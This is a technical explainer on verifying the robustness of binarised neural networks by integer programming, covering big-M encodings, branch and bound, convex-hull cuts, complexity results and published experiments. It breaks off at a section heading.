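# Verifying binarised neural networks by integer programming, and what convex-hull cuts add

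## Binarised networks, robustness verification and branch and bound

A binarised neural network (BNN) is a feedforward neural network whose hidden neurons output one of two values and whose weights are −1 or +1. Some versions also allow a weight of 0, which removes the connection. In a feedforward network, numbers pass in one direction, from input to output. The input layer holds the data, such as the pixels of an image, each hidden layer computes its values from the layer before it, and the output layer produces one score per class. The network's answer is the class with the highest score.

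Almost everything inside a binarised network is discrete, so the question of whether a small change to the input can change the answer can be written exactly as an integer program. Such a program maximises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. General-purpose solvers often struggle with this one. To help them, researchers have added inequalities that describe one or two neurons as tightly as possible, which sometimes shorten the search and sometimes lengthen it.

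### Why binarise a network

Networks are binarised to reduce the memory and circuitry they need. In *Binarized Neural Networks*, Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016) trained networks whose weights and activations (the outputs of the neurons) take only the values −1 and +1. Storing each weight in one bit instead of 32 cuts the memory for weights by a factor of 32. Binarisation also simplifies the arithmetic, because the product of two such numbers is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. A weighted sum therefore reduces to counting agreements, which a chip can detect with XNOR gates. An XNOR gate occupies one slice of a Xilinx FPGA (a reprogrammable chip), whereas a 32-bit floating-point multiplier occupies about 200.

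Binarisation reduced accuracy less than researchers had expected. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the two implementations by Courbariaux and colleagues misclassified 0.96% and 1.40% of the test images, compared with 0.94% for a conventional network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they misclassified 10.15% and 11.40%, clearly worse than the best conventional result in the comparison, 7.62%.

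BNNs have since come into use on small devices. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, mention object detection and image recognition on edge devices, and give the example of a delivery drone that misreads an object in unusual light and collides with it. They also note that a binarised network may not keep the properties of the full-precision network it replaces, so a proof about the original does not cover the binarised version.

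### One layer at a time

The definition here follows Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*. Number the layers from 0 (the input) to L + 1 (the output), with L hidden layers in between. Let x be the vector that arrives at a hidden layer from the layer before it. Each neuron i first forms an affine sum,

a_i = Σ_j W_ij (2x_j − 1) + b_i,

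with weights W_ij in {−1, 0, 1} and an integer bias b_i. It then applies the sign function: the output is 1 if a_i ≥ 0 and 0 if a_i < 0. The expression 2x_j − 1 turns 0 and 1 into −1 and +1, so this is the usual ±1 network in a notation that suits integer-programming solvers, which like 0/1 variables. The output layer performs only the affine step, and its sums are the class scores f_t, one for each class t.

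The input layer is the only layer whose values are not restricted to two. Its values are multiples of 1/q for some whole number q. For example, a grey value between 0 and 255 becomes a multiple of 1/255 between 0 and 1.

Real BNNs contain one more operation. Between the sum and the sign comes batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each neuron's sum with constants from training. It looks like a nuisance for an exact encoding, since those constants are arbitrary real numbers. But it disappears. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, write the normalised value as

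z = α (s + b − μ)/σ + γ,

where s is the weighted sum of the ±1 inputs, b is a real-valued bias, μ and σ > 0 are the mean and standard deviation from training, and α and γ are learned. The neuron outputs +1 exactly when z ≥ 0. If α is positive, that condition rearranges to s ≥ μ − b − σγ/α. The left side is always an integer, so rounding the right side up to the next integer C changes nothing, and the neuron is a plain threshold: output +1 when s ≥ C.

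Their example has two inputs with weights +1 and −1, and the constants b = −0.5, α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. The right side comes to about −1.27, which rounds up to C = −1, so one integer replaces the five real constants. Since s can only be −2, 0 or 2, the neuron outputs −1 only when the first input is −1 and the second is +1, and outputs +1 for the other three input patterns.

When α is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, so the neuron outputs +1 when s is at most the threshold. Narodytska and colleagues round the threshold down in this case but mistakenly keep the original direction of the comparison. Negating the weights and threshold restores the standard form. When α = 0, the output is constant and depends only on the sign of γ. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) makes the same reduction for 0/1 inputs, where each neuron tests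 whether enough of its inputs have the right value.

### The verification problem

Fix a trained network, an input x̄ that it assigns to the correct class t̄, and a distance ε. The allowed inputs are all valid inputs x within distance ε of x̄. Kim and Luedtke call x̄ ε-verified if the network gives every one of them the class t̄. To decide this, consider

the maximum of f_t(x) − f_t̄(x) over all allowed inputs x and all wrong classes t ≠ t̄.

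If the maximum is positive, some allowed input gives a wrong class a higher score than the correct one. If it is zero or negative, no such input exists and x̄ is ε-verified. (A tie counts as verified under this definition.)

Distance can be measured with different norms. The ℓ₁ norm adds up the absolute changes of all pixels, so an attacker may concentrate the whole allowed change on a few of them. The ℓ∞ norm limits each pixel's change separately. Both limits can be written as linear constraints, while the Euclidean ℓ₂ norm needs a quadratic one. Trying every allowed input is infeasible under any of these norms. For example, an MNIST image has 784 pixels, and if each may change by at most one grey level, there are up to 3⁷⁸⁴ images, roughly 10³⁷⁴.

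Only the sign of the maximum matters, so a solver can stop before finding its exact value. If the solver finds an allowed input with a positive value, that input is adversarial, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once. The solver can also stop once it has an upper bound of zero or less, which proves that no allowed input is adversarial, but one has to trust the solver that computed the bound.

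According to *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025), fast methods that propagate bounds through the layers have repeatedly reached incorrect conclusions in the annual neural network verification competitions. Integer-programming solvers calculate in floating-point arithmetic, and Yang and colleagues warn that the resulting numerical problems can compromise the search. So although the integer-programming formulation is exact, the software is exact only up to rounding.

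Searching for an adversarial input is easier than proving that none exists. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (2018) formulates the search for the best attack as a mixed-integer program (some variables integer, others continuous), finds that this scales poorly, and proposes a faster heuristic called IProp. As Kim and Luedtke note, such a heuristic can show that an input is not ε-verified, but its failure to find an attack does not prove that the input is ε-verified. A complete method can also be run repeatedly with larger and smaller values of ε to narrow down the smallest change that alters the class.

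### How hard the problem is

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows polynomially with the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The classic NP-complete problem is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true.

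Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a two-class BNN outputs +1 for some input of ±1 values. The problem is in NP because one run of the network checks a proposed input. To prove hardness, they build a small BNN that evaluates a logical formula in the standard form, an "and" of three-input "ors". In this network, +1 means true, −1 means false, and a weight of −1 negates a variable. A neuron with three inputs and bias 2 computes "or", since its sum is −1 when all three are false and at least +1 otherwise. A neuron with m inputs and bias −(m − 1) computes "and", since its sum is +1 when all m are true and at most −1 otherwise. The network therefore outputs +1 for some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

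This still leaves open whether robustness around a given image is hard, since the input there is an image with grey values. Goyal and Dutta show that the problem is also NP-complete when an attacker places a rectangular window on the image and chooses each pixel inside it freely (non-uniform occlusion). In their construction the window covers the entire image, and a first layer compares every pixel with 127.5 to produce the true and false values for the formula network. The construction also works for the verification problem above with the ℓ∞ norm and ε = 1, which also lets every pixel take any value. Strictly, the NP-complete question is whether a misclassified input exists, and "is x̄ ε-verified?" is its complement.

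The problem becomes easy if the occlusion is uniform, meaning that every pixel in the window takes the same value c. For a fixed window position, the sum in each neuron of the first hidden layer is then a linear function of c, so its sign changes at most once as c increases. If that layer has N neurons, these sign changes divide the values of c into at most N + 1 intervals. Within each interval, the outputs of the first hidden layer are constant, and so are those of every later layer, so testing one value per interval is enough.

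Goyal and Dutta illustrate this with a six-pixel image whose last four pixels are covered. The two neurons of the first hidden layer have the sums 2c + 2 and 2c + 3, which gives breakpoints at −1 and −1.5 and the test values −1.6, −1.5 and −1. With their stated weights, the network outputs the third class below −1.5, the first class from −1.5 up to −1, and the third class again from −1 on. Some values in the table printed with the example differ from those the weights produce. Because the class can change and then change back, testing only the darkest and brightest patches can miss a change.

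Their running-time formula also needs a correction. It calculates the time for one run of the network by multiplying the sizes of all the layers, and this product grows exponentially with depth. The time is actually a sum, with one term for each pair of neighbouring layers, and with that correction the polynomial bound holds. For a 28 × 28 image and 100 neurons in the first hidden layer, the method needs fewer than 80,000 runs, which takes little computation. The method is feasible because the attacker chooses only one number. If the attacker made a separate choice for each of several hundred pixels, there would be far too many regions to test.

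The general problem is NP-hard, but it should not be described as needing exponential time. That claim used to rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT (SAT with three literals per clause) takes at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables and some fixed c > 0. An algorithm from OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Whether P equals NP remains open, as does whether a polynomial-time verifier exists. The refutation has not changed practice, since Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers anything a computer can store. Fortnow expects that no version of it will ever beat the search method inside today's SAT solvers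 (Computational Complexity, *Another Step Towards Optiland*, 2026).

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, which here means networks built from logical formulas. Verifying a trained digit classifier with a modest ε may still be manageable, depending on how well the search can discard many possibilities at once.

### Branch and bound on a square

The standard search method for integer programs is branch and bound, and two variables are enough to see it work. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1, and

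maximise 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 3 subject to 2x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 3.

The objective is the score difference f_t − f_t̄, so a maximum of zero or less means the input is verified. The four candidate solutions are the corners of a unit square, and the constraint cuts off the corner (1, 1) along the line from (1, ½) to (½, 1). The remaining corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), have objective values −3, 0 and −1, so the maximum is 0 and the input is verified.

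Listing corners works for two variables, but the largest network that Kim and Luedtke test has 1,100 hidden neurons, each with its own 0/1 variable, and 2¹¹⁰⁰ patterns are far too many to list. A solver therefore begins by dropping the requirement that the variables be integers. The resulting problem, called the LP (linear program) relaxation, is easy to solve. Its feasible region is the whole five-sided area that remains after the slanted line cuts off part of the square. Every integer solution lies in that area, so the LP maximum is an upper bound on the integer maximum. Here the LP optimum is at (1, ½), with the value 1. This bound is positive, so it doesn't settle the question, and the point itself is not a valid solution because x₂ must be 0 or 1.

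The solver therefore branches, creating one subproblem with x₂ = 0 and another with x₂ = 1. For x₂ = 0 the LP optimum is (1, 0) with value 0, so nothing in this branch can be positive and the solver discards it. For x₂ = 1 the LP optimum is (½, 1) with value ½, so the solver splits again. With x₁ = 0 the value is −1, and x₁ = 1 violates the constraint. This proves that no feasible solution has a positive value, after five nodes, where a node is one subproblem with its LP. On a real network the tree may have millions of nodes or very few, depending mostly on how soon the LP bound of a branch drops to zero.

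### Cuts and convex hulls

The relaxation in the example is weak because the slanted line leaves a strip that contains no integer solution. A valid inequality, or cut, can remove part of this strip. It is a linear inequality that every integer solution satisfies and some fractional points violate.

All three surviving corners satisfy 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, but the LP optimum (1, ½) does not, because the left side is 2.5 there. Adding this inequality moves the LP optimum to (½, 1) and lowers the bound from 1 to ½. Adding its mirror image, x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 2, removes that point too and moves the optimum to (⅔, ⅔), where the bound is ⅓, still positive. All three corners also satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, and adding this inequality instead of the other two lowers the bound to 0, so the solver completes the proof at the first node, without branching.

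The last inequality follows a side of the convex hull of the integer solutions, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. For points on a flat board, the hull is the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched around pins at those points. Here the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) form a triangle whose long side lies on x₁ + x₂ = 1. The first two cuts touch the triangle only at a corner, so they leave slack. Tightening a linear inequality past a side of the hull would exclude an integer solution. Over the hull, the LP maximum equals the integer maximum, because a linear function on such a shape reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corners are integer solutions.

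This suggests a loop that starts by solving the LP. If the optimum is fractional, the solver looks for an inequality in some known family that this point violates, a step called separation. It adds the inequality as a cut and solves again, repeating until it finds no violated inequality or the bound is good enough. It then branches if necessary. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* cites 1996 work by Balas, Ceria and Cornuéjols that places such cuts inside a branch-and-bound framework for general 0/1 programs.

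The convex hull of the complete verification problem would make search unnecessary, but nobody can expect to have it, since writing it down in a usable form would solve an NP-hard problem. Researchers can describe the hull of a small piece, such as one neuron with its inputs, or two neurons that share their inputs. Even for one neuron, Kim and Luedtke give inequalities for every subset of the inputs, and 100 inputs have 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, so separation is the only practical way to use them.

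Combining the exact convex hulls of individual constraints does not generally give the convex hull of the whole problem. Suppose one constraint permits only (0, 0) and (1, 1), and another only (1, 0) and (0, 1). No point satisfies both, but their hulls are the two diagonals of the unit square, which cross at (½, ½), so an LP that imposes both hulls returns that point. The neurons of a BNN share inputs and feed each other, so gaps of this kind are to be expected, and tightening each neuron separately may leave most of the overall gap in place.

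A tighter relaxation should mean fewer nodes, because bounds fall to zero higher up in the tree. But every added inequality makes the LP larger and slower to solve at each remaining node, and separation takes time too. If the cuts make each LP three times as slow, the tree has to shrink to less than a third of its size before the solver saves any time. Because the search can stop early, a large improvement in the bound can also matter less than a small one. A cut that lowers the first bound from 40 to 20 leaves the verification question open at that node, whereas a drop from 1 to 0 ends the search. If an adversarial input exists, the search can end only when the solver finds it, and better bounds help with that indirectly at most.

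Branch and bound on BNNs starts from an LP bound far above the true maximum. Kim and Luedtke attribute this gap to the big-M constraints of the usual encoding, which use large coefficients to switch a neuron's inequalities on and off. Yang and colleagues also find that weak LP relaxations make the bounding step less effective on these networks.

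## Encoding a binarised network with big-M constraints

Integer programming solvers accept linear constraints, but the sign function in a hidden neuron is not linear. The standard encoding uses a pair of big-M constraints for each neuron, and the neuron's output determines which of the two is active. When every variable is 0 or 1, the pair describes the neuron exactly. The LP relaxation lets the output take any value between 0 and 1, so the constraints allow far more combinations of inputs and output than the neuron can produce.

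### Two constraints for one neuron

Take a neuron whose inputs x_j are themselves outputs of hidden neurons, so that each is 0 or 1. Its weights are W_j, its bias is b and its output is u. The neuron outputs 1 when Σ_j W_j (2x_j − 1) + b ≥ 0, which rearranges to

2 Σ_j W_j x_j ≥ Σ_j W_j − b.

Call the left side S and the right side T. T is a fixed integer, and S is twice an integer, so S is always even. If T is odd, S can never equal it, and replacing T by the next even number changes nothing. That number is 2⌈T/2⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The neuron therefore outputs 1 when S is at least 2⌈T/2⌉, and 0 when S is at most 2⌈T/2⌉ − 2. Kim and Luedtke use the letter R for the odd number in between:

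R = 2⌈(Σ_j W_j − b)/2⌉ − 1.

An output of 1 then means S ≥ R + 1, and an output of 0 means S ≤ R − 1.

Each of these inequalities should apply for one value of u. For the other value it has to give way to something that is true anyway, and the extremes of S serve that purpose. S is smallest when every input with weight −1 is 1 and every input with weight +1 is 0, which gives LB = −2 × (number of −1 weights). The opposite pattern gives UB = 2 × (number of +1 weights). The two constraints are

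S ≥ (R − LB + 1) u + LB,

S ≤ (UB − R + 1) u + R − 1.

With u = 1, the first inequality becomes S ≥ R + 1 and the second becomes S ≤ UB, which always holds. With u = 0, the first becomes S ≥ LB, which always holds, and the second becomes S ≤ R − 1. The coefficients of u are the "big M" constants. Lemma 1 in Kim and Luedtke's paper gives this formulation for all hidden layers after the first. It extends a formulation from *Single-neuron convexifications for binarized neural networks* (Han and Gómez, 2021) that assumed zero bias and nonzero weights.

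Narodytska and colleagues had already used the parity step in 2017, when they translated networks into logical formulas. For their two-input neuron with weights +1 and −1 and threshold −1, the condition in 0/1 variables is x₁ − x₂ ≥ −½. The left side is a whole number, so the condition is the same as x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.

### A neuron with three inputs

Now let a neuron have three inputs, all with weight +1, and a bias of 0. It takes a majority vote, so u = 1 when at least two inputs are 1. Here T = 3, R = 3, LB = 0 and UB = 6. After division by 2 the constraints are

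x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2u,

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 2u + 1.

Without the rounding, one would work directly with the affine sum a = S − T, which runs from −3 to 3, and require a ≤ 3u and a ≥ −3(1 − u). That version is also correct for 0/1 variables, since a is odd here and can't be zero. The two versions differ in what they permit once u may be fractional:

| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | Output of the neuron | Range of u with rounding | Range of u without rounding |
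|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 to ½ | 0 to ⅔ |
| 1½ | none (inputs are fractional) | ¼ to ¾ | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 1 | ½ to 1 | ⅓ to 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The row for 1½ includes the point where all three inputs are ½. At that point, the unrounded constraints allow the full range of u, while the rounded ones halve it.

No linear inequality could narrow it further at that point. The real neuron outputs 1 for the input (1, 1, 1) and 0 for the inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The average of these four patterns is the input (½, ½, ½) with output ¼. Any linear inequality that holds for all four also holds for their average, so it must allow u = ¼. Swapping every 0 and 1 gives the same argument for u = ¾.

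The rows for 1 and 2 are different. With inputs (1, 0, 0), the relaxation allows u = ½, although every input is a whole number and the true output is 0. The neuron's convex-hull inequalities remove such points.

### With more inputs, more slack

Hidden layers in practice have a hundred neurons or more, and the constraints get looser as the number of inputs grows. With 100 inputs, all weights +1 and bias 0, the constants are T = 100, R = 99, LB = 0 and UB = 200, and the constraints become

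Σ_j x_j ≥ 50u,

Σ_j x_j ≤ 51u + 49.

When all inputs are ½, their sum is 50. The first constraint then requires u ≤ 1 and the second requires u ≥ 1/51, so u can take any value from about 0.02 to 1.

The same calculation works for any number n of inputs with nonzero weights, with bias 0 and all inputs at ½. The range runs from 1/(n + 1) to n/(n + 1) for odd n, and from 2/(n + 2) to 1 for even n. The signs of the weights don't matter, because replacing x_j by 1 − x_j turns a weight of −1 into +1 and leaves the value ½ unchanged. Rounding removes half of the range when n = 3 but only 2% when n = 100.

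The first hidden layer is worse still. Its inputs are pixels with values in multiples of 1/q, so S is a multiple of 2/q, and T rounds up to the next multiple of 2/q. Kim and Luedtke's constant for this layer is

R = (2/q)⌈q(Σ_j W_j − b)/2⌉ − 1/q,

and the two constraints keep their form, with 1/q in place of 1. If the majority neuron had three grey pixels with q = 255 as its inputs, the constraints would be

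x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ (383/255) u,

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ (383/255) u + 382/255.

At (½, ½, ½) the constraints allow u to range from 1/766 to 765/766. The formula for odd n gives the same range with n = 765, because a pixel with 255 steps enters the sum as 255 binary inputs would, each worth 1/255. For black-and-white images, q is 1 and the first layer has the same constraints as the other layers.

The rounding in the first layer depends on the pixels being discrete, so the program must enforce this. Kim and Luedtke add an integer variable y_j between 0 and q for each pixel and set y_j = q x_j. To limit the perturbation in the ℓ∞ norm, the program requires −ε ≤ x_j − x̄_j ≤ ε for each pixel. For the ℓ₁ norm, one can introduce a variable d_j for the size of each change, with d_j ≥ x_j − x̄_j and d_j ≥ x̄_j − x_j, and require Σ_j d_j ≤ ε. Together with the two big-M constraints per hidden neuron, these constraints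 fully describe the network and its allowed inputs. The program is small by the standards of the field, with 2,200 big-M constraints for the 1,100 hidden neurons of Kim and Luedtke's largest network.

### How the slack compounds

The looseness of the relaxation builds up across layers, because the extra outputs it allows in one layer become possible inputs to the next. It would do little harm if it affected only one neuron.

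Suppose three majority neurons all receive the same three inputs, each at ½, and a fourth majority neuron receives their outputs. In the real network the first three would always give the same output, but in the relaxation each can independently take any value from ¼ to ¾. If all three take ¾, their sum is 2¼ and the fourth neuron can output 1. If all three take ¼, their sum is ¾ and it can output 0. After two layers, a single fixed input is therefore compatible with every value of u.

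In wide layers this happens at once. Suppose each layer has 100 neurons with bias 0 and no zero weights. If all outputs of one layer are ½, the LP allows every neuron in the next layer to take any value between 1/51 and 1, including ½. All outputs can therefore stay at ½ until the last hidden layer, where each can take whichever value in that range raises the objective most. A neuron there affects the score difference only if its weights to the two classes differ. Suppose 25 of the 100 neurons raise the difference by 2 when they output 1, another 25 raise it by 2 when they output 0, and the rest have no effect. The largest possible difference would be 100 if the network below that layer were ignored. The LP reaches about 98, so the constraints from the earlier layers barely tighten the bound.

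Values of ½ arise easily in the first hidden layer. With the bounds LB and UB above, a first-layer neuron can take the value ½ whenever S lies less than halfway from the threshold to either of its extremes, and a sum of several hundred terms with mixed signs usually lies well within that range. This is true even for ε = 0, when only one input is allowed and a single run of the network answers the verification question. Solvers tighten some of these coefficients before they start the search, so the relaxation they use can be better than the one given here.

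The LP gaps that Kim and Luedtke report are consistent with this, with some reservations. They define the gap as the LP bound minus the best solution found, divided by the largest score difference that any 0/1 pattern in the last hidden layer could produce. Without cuts, the average gap was 121% for a network with hidden layers of 200 and 100 neurons, 137% with a third layer of 100, and 144% with a fourth. In the series that starts with layers of 300 and 200, the gap grew from 131% to 151% and then 179%. Some of that growth may not come from the LP bound. The bound can't exceed the largest possible score difference, so a gap above 100% requires a best solution below zero, and a more negative best solution also widens the gap. The values of ε also differed between networks.

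Yang and colleagues tested more directly how often the LP bound alone is enough to prove robustness. They tested 100 MNIST images on two networks, each with two hidden layers of 500 neurons, using the unrounded constraints. In the first network, where about a third of the weights are zero, the LP bound certified 83 images when each pixel could change by a quarter of a grey level, 31 at half a grey level, and 1 at one full grey level. A branch-and-bound solver with a limit of 600 seconds proved 95, 94 and 50 images robust in the same three settings, so the low LP counts are due far more to the weak bound than to any fragility of the network. In the second network, where about a fifth of the weights are zero, the LP bound certified 14 images at a quarter of a grey level and none at half.

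### Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina: optimal attacks and a heuristic

In 2017, Narodytska and colleagues gave a mixed-integer encoding of a BNN, with separate equations for the weighted sum and the batch normalisation, and big-M constraints for the sign function. They used it as a first step towards a logical formula. Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina studied the integer program itself in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*.

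Their program looks for the best attack on an image. Each pixel may change by a continuous amount between −ε and ε, and the objective is the score of one chosen target class minus the score of the class that the network predicts. For each hidden neuron with affine sum a and output h, they require

a ≤ U h and a ≥ L (1 − h),

where L and U are lower and upper bounds on a. For the majority neuron, with L = −3 and U = 3, this is the unrounded version in the table.

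Khalil and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 100 to 500 neurons, and others with three to five layers of 100. They attacked 100 test images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images in the same format, and always targeted the class with the second-highest score. On MNIST with ε = 0.01, the commercial solver Gurobi solved every instance for the network with two layers of 100 neurons, in 27 seconds on average. With two layers of 200, the average rose to 777 seconds. For larger ε, most runs reached the time limit. The paper gives this limit as both 3 minutes and 1,800 seconds, but only the second is consistent with an average of 777. Khalil and colleagues mostly blamed the weak LP relaxation, and suspected that Gurobi's built-in heuristics work poorly on neural networks.

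The heuristic IProp avoids solving the full program by working backwards one layer at a time. It starts at the last hidden layer, where it is easy to tell which output of each neuron would help the attacker. Achieving all of these outputs at once is usually impossible when ε is small, so each round targets only the neurons that already have the helpful output and a small random selection of those that do not. An integer program for a single layer then finds outputs of the previous layer that would produce as many of these targets as possible. Among equally good solutions, it chooses the one closest to the current outputs, since a small change is more likely to be achievable. IProp repeats this step back to the image, where the last program searches for a perturbation within ε. It then runs the perturbed image through the network and keeps the perturbation if the score difference has improved.

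The one-layer programs are still NP-hard, but Gurobi solved them in a few seconds. The random selection starts at 5% of the layer's width and shrinks by half after five rounds without progress.

Khalil and colleagues compared IProp with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a standard attack that follows the gradient of the network's output. A BNN has no useful gradient, since its output is constant except where it jumps, so FGSM has to use the gradient of a smoothed substitute. In one small network, the substitute's scores behaved quite differently from the real ones as a single input varied. IProp changed the predicted class more often than FGSM for nearly every network and ε tested. On small networks with small ε, IProp came close to the success rate of the exact program. Starting IProp from the result of five seconds of FGSM could improve it substantially.

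A round of IProp fails when the outputs it chose for some layer are unreachable within ε. Other choices might have worked, and the procedure doesn't record which ones it has ruled out, so its failures prove nothing about robustness. The full program does record them, as branches the solver has discarded, but that part of the solve became too slow.

### Lazarus and Kochenderfer: verification times against ordinary networks

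In *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) asked whether a BNN is easier to verify than an ordinary network trained for the same task. Their program has no objective. Its constraints encode the network, restrict the input to the allowed set, and require the output to violate the desired property. Any feasible solution is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that there is none, the property holds. The constraints for the sign function are the same as in the earlier program, with bounds −k and k, where k is the number of inputs. Lazarus and Kochenderfer also give constraints for maximum operations and for ReLU neurons, which output max(0, a), so the method covers networks that are only partly binarised.

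The MNIST images were converted to black and white, and each one was verified under the ℓ∞ norm with a limit of 120 seconds. The times below are averages and maxima over the runs that finished.

| Network | ε | Mean time (s) | Longest time (s) | Timeouts | Test accuracy | Images verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binarised | 0.1 | 0.223 | 3.21 | none | 95.6% | 88.24% |
| Full precision | 0.1 | 5.47 | 28.12 | 0.05% | 98.22% | 94.33% |
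| Binarised | 0.3 | 0.194 | 4.54 | none | 95.6% | 61.78% |
| Full precision | 0.3 | 7.12 | 41.33 | 1.02% | 98.22% | 80.68% |

Lazarus and Kochenderfer summarise this as a tenfold reduction in time. The longest times fit that figure, but the means differ by factors of about 25 and 37. Some of the reduction may come from the binarised network being less robust, since finding a counterexample tends to take less time than proving that none exists. At ε = 0.3 the solver verified 62% of the images for the binarised network, against 81% for the full-precision one. The conversion to black and white probably helped as well. If the perturbation acts on the grey values before the conversion, as the falling share of verified images suggests, only pixels within ε of the cut-off can flip, and most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. These times aren't comparable with the 777 seconds reported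 by Khalil and colleagues, who perturbed every pixel continuously and searched for the best attack.

In the second experiment, Lazarus and Kochenderfer binarised a controller that advises aircraft how to avoid a collision, and tested part of one safety property from earlier work on the full-precision controller. To keep the problem small, they fixed the speeds of both aircraft, the previous advisory and the time until the loss of vertical separation. Verifying the full-precision network took 41.44 seconds, and the property held. A BNN with full-precision inputs took 2.37 seconds but violated the property. A BNN with 8-bit inputs took 5.73 seconds and satisfied it. Lazarus and Kochenderfer report a speed-up of about 20 times, which roughly matches the BNN that violated the property. The BNN that satisfied it was only about 7 times faster to verify than the full-precision network. Both binarised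 controllers also had a higher training loss (1,634 and 2,174) than the full-precision one (1,203), and Lazarus and Kochenderfer acknowledge that coarser inputs can change a controller's behaviour considerably. The experiment covers only one property and three networks, so it is weak evidence for a general speed-up.

### How the encodings compare in tightness

Yang and colleagues, whose own method replaces the LP with a semidefinite relaxation, remark that the constraints in these two earlier programs are looser than the linear ones they use for comparison. Let y be the neuron's output as −1 or +1, and let n be the number of inputs, all with nonzero weights. Yang and colleagues use the lower bound

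y ≥ 2a/(n + b) − 1,

and they attribute to the earlier programs

y ≥ 4a/(n + b) − 3.

The second bound is much weaker. For the majority neuron, it has no effect until a exceeds 1.5, half of its maximum. However, the earlier papers also contain a better bound. Substituting h = (y + 1)/2 and U = n + b into a ≤ U h gives y ≥ 2a/(n + b) − 1, which is Yang and colleagues' lower bound. The constraint with L gives their upper bound in the same way. All three programs therefore have the same relaxation when they use the same L and U, but rounding makes Kim and Luedtke's tighter.

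For wide layers the rounding tightens the relaxation only slightly, as the example with 100 inputs showed, but it has two other benefits. First, it resolves ties. Without rounding, the constraints a ≤ U h and a ≥ L (1 − h) allow both values of h when a = 0, although the neuron outputs 1. For a neuron with 100 random inputs and bias 0, ties occur about 8% of the time. The extra freedom can only raise the maximum, so a proof of robustness remains valid, but the solver may return an "attack" that fails on the real network. In practice, the constants of batch normalisation make exact ties unlikely unless one folds those constants into an integer threshold.

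Rounding the thresholds also makes the program less sensitive to floating-point error. Yang and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose computed sum is −1.95 · 10⁻¹⁴. A small error could make this sum positive and flip the output, so they add a margin of 10⁻⁷ around zero in their integer program. Rounded thresholds already provide a wide margin. In the later hidden layers, the closest values of S on either side of the threshold are R − 1 and R + 1, which are 2 apart. In the first layer, with 255 grey steps, they are 2/255 apart, or about 0.008. A program with continuous pixels has no such gap in its first layer.

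The older program can be tighter in one respect, because Khalil and colleagues calculate L and U from the image and ε, while Kim and Luedtke calculate LB and UB from the weights alone and use the same constants for every image and every ε. For example, a first-layer neuron might have 392 weights of each sign, b = 0, and a sum Σ_j W_j x_j + b equal to 5 for the original image, with the pixels entering the sum directly, as in Khalil and colleagues' program. With ε = 0.01 under the ℓ∞ norm, no perturbation can change the sum by more than 7.84, so U is at most 12.84. At the original image, the constraint a ≤ U h then forces h to be at least 0.39. Bounds from the weights alone would give U = 392 and force h to be at least 0.013. Kim and Luedtke use ε separately, to prove that some neurons have the same output for every allowed input, and replace those neurons with constants.

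## One program for all wrong classes, or one for each

The big-M constraints encode the hidden layers. The integer program also needs a linear objective and a description of the allowed inputs. The objective is harder to write because the verification problem takes a maximum over several wrong classes.

### The allowed inputs

In Kim and Luedtke's program, the integers y_j already restrict every pixel to its grey values, so the remaining constraints only have to limit the distance from the original image x̄. Two inequalities per pixel keep the variable d_j at least as large as the change in that pixel, and setting it higher than necessary only wastes some of the allowance. The three norms then differ in a single line:

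| Norm | Limit | Example with q = 255 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | Σ_j d_j ≤ ε | ε = 1 allows 255 grey levels of change in total, over any pixels |
| ℓ∞ | d_j ≤ ε for every j | ε = 1/255 allows every pixel to change by one grey level |
| ℓ₂ | Σ_j d_j² ≤ ε² | ε = 1/32 allows 63 pixels to change by one level each, or one pixel by seven levels and 14 others by one |

With two pixels, the ℓ₁ limit is a diamond around x̄ and the ℓ∞ limit is a square, and both have straight sides. In 784 dimensions the diamond has 2⁷⁸⁴ sides, but with the extra variables d_j, 1,569 linear inequalities are enough to describe it. The ℓ₂ limit is a disc, or a ball in higher dimensions. Its boundary is curved, so no finite list of linear inequalities describes it exactly, and the program needs a quadratic constraint. The ball is convex, so branch and bound still works, but the relaxation at each node is no longer an LP.

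One could also write the ℓ₂ limit without d_j, as Σ_j (x_j − x̄_j)² ≤ ε². In preliminary tests, Kim and Luedtke found that the version with d_j performed better.

### Why the objective is not linear

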